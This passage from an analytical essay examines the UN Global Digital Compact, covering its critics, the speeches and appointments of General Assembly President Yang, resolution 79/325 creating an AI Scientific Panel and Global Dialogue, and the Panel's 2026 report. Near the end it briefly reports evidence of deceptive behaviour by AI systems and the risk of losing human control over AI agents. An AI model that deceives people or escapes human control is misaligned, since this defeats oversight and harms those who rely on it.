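Critics often call the Compact vague. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Unpacking the Global Digital Compact* (2026) attributes the vagueness to the search for broad consensus over successive revisions, and the changes to the AI objective largely support this. In Hendrix's *Reactions to the Adoption of the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024), a collection of comments from seven experts, Komaitis called the text "weak and vague", but he was referring to human rights, internet governance and connectivity.

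In the same collection, Rebecca MacKinnon of the Wikimedia Foundation replied that the text had to be broad for so many governments to adopt it, and that the details would come with implementation. Alison Gillwald of Research ICT Africa regretted the loss of commitments on equity and funding but thought reaching any agreement amid such political tension was "perhaps a triumph".

This defence works better for binding duties than for the design of the Panel. *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* (Mishra and Manger, 2025) describes the terms for the two bodies that the Assembly adopted in August 2025, again without a vote, which included an annual report from the Panel. A universal agreement could evidently be more specific than the Compact once governments negotiated the matter separately. Mishra and Manger nevertheless share the wider criticism that the Compact is broad but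 contains no enforceable commitments on human rights or environmental protection.

Consensus also brought less benefit than its defenders might have hoped. Narayanan reports that, within months of adoption, some governments were uncomfortable repeating the Compact's wording in other UN resolutions, including one on information technology and development. If they will not reuse that wording, it loses some of its value as agreed language.

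Accountability for companies is another weak point. In CIVICUS's *The Global Digital Compact could have been stronger on human rights*, Peter Micek of the digital rights group Access Now argues that the wording on large technology companies should have been firmer. In Hendrix's collection, Jan Rydzak of the World Benchmarking Alliance, which assesses companies' conduct, counted ten "soft" calls on companies. He was most doubtful about the call to "co-develop industry accountability frameworks", which he thought resembled an appeal for self-regulation. Lauren Compere, who works for an investment firm, agreed that companies should not lead the design of the rules by which others judge them.

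Both still saw some use in the Compact because campaigners and investors can cite it when they press companies, which is a modest but plausible benefit. Governments could have promised to regulate AI developers at home, even though a non-binding resolution could hardly impose legal duties on private firms. They came close in the chapter on human rights, where they committed to safeguards and "effective oversight and remedy mechanisms" for emerging technologies. The AI objective contains no comparable promise. The principles also refer to "existing concentrations of technological capacity and market power", but the AI provisions include no measure against them. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* renewed that criticism in July 2026.

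The military exclusion is hard to apply because an army and a hospital can use the same AI model. It also limits the Panel's work, since its later terms of reference confine it to the non-military domain, according to the Hariri Foundation's *AI Reports Observatory*. Defenders can point out that governments discuss military AI elsewhere. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, follows talks in the General Assembly and the Security Council and a separate series of summits on responsible military AI. The Pact's main text also has provisions on AI in conflict, to which Russia objected. Including the subject in the Compact might have endangered the Panel and the Dialogue. But some of the alternatives have far fewer participants. By Natorski's count, around 80 countries sent delegations to the military AI summits, and 58 states had endorsed an American-led declaration on military AI by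 the end of 2024.

The last major complaint is that the new bodies duplicate existing ones. The human rights organisation ARTICLE 19 warned of this in 2024, and Narayanan found considerable confusion about how the Compact fitted with existing UN work. Outside the UN, the OECD has AI principles, the G7 has a code for developers, and the Council of Europe has a convention that, unlike the Compact, legally binds its parties. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes how the G7 summit, the Dialogue's first session and two other UN technology meetings took place within about six weeks in 2026, while China prepared for its own conference in Shanghai.

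Supporters reply that the Dialogue has a different membership from other forums, even where the subjects overlap. Mishra and Manger write that it puts more than 100 countries, many in Africa, Asia and Latin America, on an equal footing after other forums had largely excluded them. Speakers at a discussion recorded in *Summary Multilateral AI Diplomacy Feb 5* (2026) made a similar case for the UN and called the launch of the Panel and the Dialogue a major diplomatic achievement. The argument is strong for countries that had no seat elsewhere, but the UN still has to show what the Dialogue adds for governments that already attend the other meetings. DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026) reports calls to coordinate the Dialogue with the Compact and other UN digital processes, but no agreement yet on how.

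## How Yang described the outcome and acted on its AI commitments

Yang spoke about the Pact on three consecutive days in September 2024 and did not mention artificial intelligence by name in any of the speeches. In November 2024 he acted on the AI commitments by appointing the two ambassadors who led the talks on the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. The Assembly set up both bodies two weeks before his term ended.

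### Speeches in September 2024

On 21 September, the day before the adoption, Yang addressed former presidents of the Assembly at South Korea's mission to the UN. In *PGA Remarks at Special UN Council of Presidents of the General Assembly* (2024), he said that the Pact and its annexes should guide governments in promoting peace and security, speeding up work on the Sustainable Development Goals (the UN's targets for 2030), fostering just and inclusive societies, and ensuring that technologies "always serve the common good of humankind". He added that the work had "only just begun".

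Yang repeated the four aims on 22 September, shortly after the Assembly adopted the Pact. In *PGA Remarks at opening segment-Summit of the Future* (2024), he also said that progress required all nations, "regardless of size or wealth", to have a seat at the table, and that the UN was where they had one. He counted the digital divide, or unequal access to digital technology, among the world's problems. He said governments had an obligation to harness science and technology, but did not mention any risk from technology itself.

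At the same opening, Guterres warned that AI development was going ahead without guardrails. The two men's different jobs may explain part of the contrast with Yang. Guterres could argue for his own proposals, whereas Yang was presenting a text that member states had been disputing an hour earlier.

In both speeches, Yang described the commitments as "the collective will of Member States". He was more accurate in his letter of 20 September, where he claimed only the broadest support.

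Yang closed the Summit on 23 September. In *PGA Remarks at the Closing Segment of the Summit of the Future* (2024), he named the Compact and said that the work "begins anew". He then listed three upcoming conferences, on landlocked developing countries, development finance and social development, where governments could continue that work. He did not mention the upcoming talks on the two AI bodies.

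The general debate, in which leaders give their yearly speeches to the Assembly, began the next day. UN News' summary of Yang's opening speech, *'If we act together,' we can overcome global challenges*, includes his remarks on the widening digital divide but nothing on AI. In his closing speech on 30 September, *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly* (2024), he listed the harmful effects of technological and digital change among the challenges that delegations had raised, but did not name AI.

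### What Yang said about AI

By January 2025 Yang was talking about AI directly. According to IISD's *UNGA President Unveils Priorities for Remainder of 79th Session*, he said the Panel would help build a reliable scientific knowledge base to close the digital divides. The Compact gives the Panel a broader purpose.

Yang made his fullest known statement on AI governance on 24 April 2025, at an event on digital public infrastructure (shared systems for services such as digital identity and payments). India's ambassador had invited him. In *Remarks by the President of the UN General Assembly* (2025), Yang described setting up the Panel and the Dialogue as one of his mandates. He said AI would shape everyone's future and argued that governments could pursue inclusive governance of it "only at the United Nations".

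Yang said AI could "unlock many of the solutions" people had sought for a decade, and that digital technologies in general were cutting costs and opening up education and healthcare. As an example, he cited an Indian vaccination system for pregnant women and children that he had seen on a visit. But 2.6 billion people had little or no internet access, and in low-income countries nine out of ten young women and adolescent girls were offline.

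Yang also called for vigilance against "myriad risks", listing misinformation and disinformation, cybercrime, and ransomware (software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays), which he said threatened critical infrastructure. All of these involve people misusing technology. He did not mention job losses, discrimination by automated systems, AI weapons, or people losing control of advanced AI. He was giving examples, so the omissions do not show that he thought these risks unimportant.

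Two weeks later, on 7 May, Yang opened the ministerial session of a UN forum on science and technology. In *Remarks by the President of the UN General Assembly*, Yang (2025) named the rapid growth of AI itself as one of "many concerns", along with misinformation and disinformation, but did not explain what worried him about it. He also called for investment in policy and regulatory frameworks to help science and innovation flourish and to put technology within everyone's reach. He did not propose any limits on AI developers.

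In an advisory for journalists that summer, his office used stronger language, warning that AI risks were "proliferating" (UN General Assembly, *At General Assembly, Member States strive to enhance global governance*, 2025). The advisory does not attribute the word to Yang.

### The argument from inclusion

Across his speeches of September 2024 and April 2025, Yang argued that AI will affect every country, that every country should therefore have a say in how it is governed, and that the UN is the place for this because every country has a seat there. This is hard to dispute as an argument about representation. The Bletchley Park summit, for instance, had only 28 participants.

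The states and companies building the strongest AI systems may not take part in the UN process, or may take part and ignore the result. A country without an AI industry has the same vote in the Assembly as the United States, but a few companies decide how to train and release the most capable systems. Yang called on technology companies to "take ownership" of carrying out the Compact, so he recognised that they mattered, but he did not say what the UN should do if they declined.

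The smaller AI summits that Britain, South Korea and France organised also produced only non-binding pledges, according to PBS's *Day 3 of the 2025 United Nations General Assembly* (2025). The leading AI states could in principle agree on binding rules more easily than 193 governments could, but so far they have not.

Inclusion is a better argument for the Panel than for UN rules on developers. Governments without leading AI companies still have to decide how to use AI in schools, hospitals and public services, and many have few experts of their own. They can benefit from an independent assessment even if the strongest AI powers ignore it. But UN rules can restrain a developer only if the developer, or a government with authority over it, cooperates.

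### Yang's appointments and the negotiations

On his first day in office, Yang kept all six co-facilitators of the Summit texts in place, according to his office's list, *Co-facilitators and Co-chairs for the intergovernmental processes in the 79th session* (UN General Assembly). On 8 November 2024, less than seven weeks after the Summit, he appointed Maritza Chan Valverde, Costa Rica's ambassador, and Héctor José Gómez Hernández, Spain's, to lead the talks on the Panel and the Dialogue, a task given to him by paragraph 57 of the Compact.

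The Compact would have allowed Yang to wait until September 2025 to make the appointment. The talks then took about eight months, so if he had made it much later, his successor would probably have had to finish them.

In a letter to governments on 2 December, the two ambassadors, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2024), wrote that Yang had asked them to work closely with member states and to involve other stakeholders meaningfully. They invited delegations to give their first views on both bodies at a meeting on 17 January 2025, which they chaired, according to the Spanish foreign ministry's *Spain and Costa Rica will act as co-facilitators in consultations* (2025). From then on they, not Yang, ran the negotiations and revised the text.

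On 17 July, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) circulated a fourth revision and placed it under the silence procedure until 1 p.m. the next day. A fifth revision followed, dated 1 August, so at least one delegation had probably objected. In mid-August, Yang's office posted the fifth revision with his letter on the final draft, the UN General Assembly's *Letter from the President of the General Assembly on Draft resolution* (2025).

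### Adoption of resolution 79/325

The Assembly adopted the draft without a vote on 26 August 2025. Yang appears to have presided. In an automatic transcript of the meeting, UN's *General Assembly* (2025), Costa Rica's representative addresses the chair as "President Yang" and thanks him for entrusting the talks to her country and Spain.

The chair said nothing of substance about AI. He read out the draft's title, asked whether he could assume the Assembly agreed to adopt it, declared it adopted and gave delegates the floor. Earlier in the meeting he had praised Kuwait's ambassador for leading the talks on Security Council reform, but he did not similarly praise Chan Valverde or Gómez Hernández.

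The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the text of resolution 79/325, settled most of the questions the Compact had left open.

| Question | Answer in resolution 79/325 |
|---|---|
| Size of the Panel | 40 members, serving in a personal capacity for three years |
| Selection | The Secretary-General recommends a list after an open call, and the Assembly appoints the members |
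| Limits on membership | At most two members of the same nationality or affiliation; no UN employees |
| Reports | One summary report a year, with thematic briefs as the Panel sees fit |
| Policy advice | Reports are to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" |
| Link between the two bodies | The Panel presents its annual report at the Dialogue |
| Timing of the Dialogue | Up to two days a year, in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027 |
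| Result of the Dialogue | A summary written by its two co-chairs |
| Money | Existing UN resources and voluntary contributions |

The Panel can therefore describe a danger and assess the evidence for it, but it is not supposed to tell governments which policy to adopt. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. The resolution does not bar employees of AI companies from serving, so disclosure is the main safeguard against their influence.

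A UN official estimated the known costs at $12,800 for 2025 and $60,000 to $100,000 a year after that. He said the estimate did not cover members' travel, which voluntary contributions were supposed to pay for, and that the cost of meetings was still unknown.

Governments also had to decide whether the Dialogue would produce a negotiated outcome. The G77 had wanted one every two years, and Iran regretted that the resolution did not provide for this. Under the compromise, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, will consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. These will feed into the review of the Compact.

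### What governments said about the resolution

Iraq's representative, speaking for the G77 and China, supported the result but said the bloc's flexibility did not mean it had given up its main demands, especially for help building AI capacity. The European Union, which had wanted an independent Panel and a Dialogue open to companies and civil society, was "not entirely satisfied" with the text. The United Kingdom warned that the limit of two members per nationality did not entitle any country to a place.

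Russia, which had led the opposition to the Pact, welcomed the resolution and praised the co-facilitators. It stressed that both bodies must stay out of military matters. China wanted the UN to lead on global AI governance and mentioned its own proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization. Argentina disassociated itself from the whole resolution because it had already disassociated itself from the Pact.

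The United States also let the resolution pass. It disassociated itself from references to the Sustainable Development Goals and to gender, and rejected attempts by global bodies to exert "undue influence" over AI governance. It considered the Panel a non-binding scientific process and saw no need for the Dialogue to agree on common understandings. In 2024 the United States had mainly complained about duplication, but by August 2025, under a new administration, it objected to global governance of AI as such.

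In *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger*, Rahimi-Midani (2025) writes that all 193 member states had reached consensus. This claim overlooks Argentina and makes the American position look more favourable than it was.

### The end of Yang's term

Three days after the adoption, Yang sent member states a letter about the meeting that would launch the Dialogue (UN General Assembly, *Letter from the President of the General Assembly on High-level multi-stakeholder informal*, 2025). The resolution scheduled that meeting for the next session, so he did not chair it.

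In his last speech as president, on 9 September 2025, Yang welcomed the creation of the Panel and the Dialogue. According to the prepared text, the UN General Assembly's *PGA Remarks, "Closing of the 79th Session"* (2025), he did so in one sentence of a passage on sustainable development and digital divides. This was consistent with how he had presented the Panel in January. He spoke at greater length about Security Council reform, and said his office had organised the translation of the Pact into 33 languages.

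His successor, Annalena Baerbock of Germany, spoke at the launch of the Dialogue on 25 September (*Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*, 2025). On 31 October she announced the co-chairs of the Dialogue's first full session in the UN General Assembly's *Letter from the President of the General Assembly on Appointment of Co-Chairs* (2025).

### The vote on the Panel's members

On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed the 40 people whom Guterres had recommended for the Panel. The United States asked for a recorded vote, according to the UN's account of the meeting. Newsday reported a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 member states recorded no position. The objection raised in the Assembly was that the Panel went beyond the UN's mandate, according to *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*,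 a report from the UN information centre UNRIC.

In less than six months, the United States went from disassociating itself from particular phrases to voting against the Panel's membership. Argentina, which had rejected the entire resolution in August, did not vote against the appointments.

The vote illustrates both sides of Yang's argument. Because every state has one vote, the United States could not stop other governments from setting up the Panel. Guterres made much the same case for it as Yang had, saying it would let states take part on an equal footing whatever their technological capacity. But a majority in the Assembly cannot make the United States act on the Panel's findings or require American companies to share information with it.

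Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026) that governments need scientific assessments that take account of political realities, but scientists need freedom from political influence. The Panel's structure reflects both needs, since governments appoint its members but the UN does not review or approve its findings.

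### The first report and the Geneva Dialogue

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, as its co-chairs. On 1 July 2026 it published its first report, *Preliminary Report*, which covers seven areas, from the science of AI to its effects on the economy, security and human rights. Its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The complexity of the tasks that AI can handle was doubling every four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026).

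The Panel also said that governments need scientific evidence to govern AI well, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. Bengio pointed to growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI systems. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes him as saying that science cannot guarantee that more capable systems will not cause catastrophic harm, either on their own or in the hands of malicious users. These concerns go well beyond the risks Yang had listed in April 2025.

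In September 2026 the Panel announced its first thematic brief, on the risk of losing human control over AI agents, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, days after the preliminary report came out. Organisers reported thousands of participants and grouped the discussions under four themes, according to *Setting the Scene*, a UN transcript of the opening. Under the resolution, the session was not required to negotiate any commitments. The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, with the Panel's next annual report as its scientific basis.

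### The review of the Compact

Governments will review the Compact at a high-level meeting during the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. Under resolution 79/325, they may then decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue should continue under their present arrangements. The Panel's members will still be partway through their three-year terms.

According to IISD, Yang argued in July 2025 that the 2028 review of the Pact should be linked to the Compact's review at the 2027 meeting, so that governments did not do the same work twice. In December 2025, member states encouraged the 2027 meeting to consider how well the Compact fitted with older UN agreements on the information society, according to IISD's *UNGA Adopts Outcome of High-level Meeting on WSIS+20*.

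The president of the 81st session, Khalilur Rahman of Bangladesh, is responsible for appointing co-facilitators for the review. He won the post by 99 votes to 91 and was due to take over from Baerbock on 8 September 2026, according to IISD. The UN's *Follow-up and review action 13*, a page on the Compact's implementation, lists the appointment as a future step to be taken between September 2026 and September 2027, so it was not overdue in December 2026. The co-facilitators will first lead consultations on how to organise the meeting, while the Secretary-General prepares a progress report.
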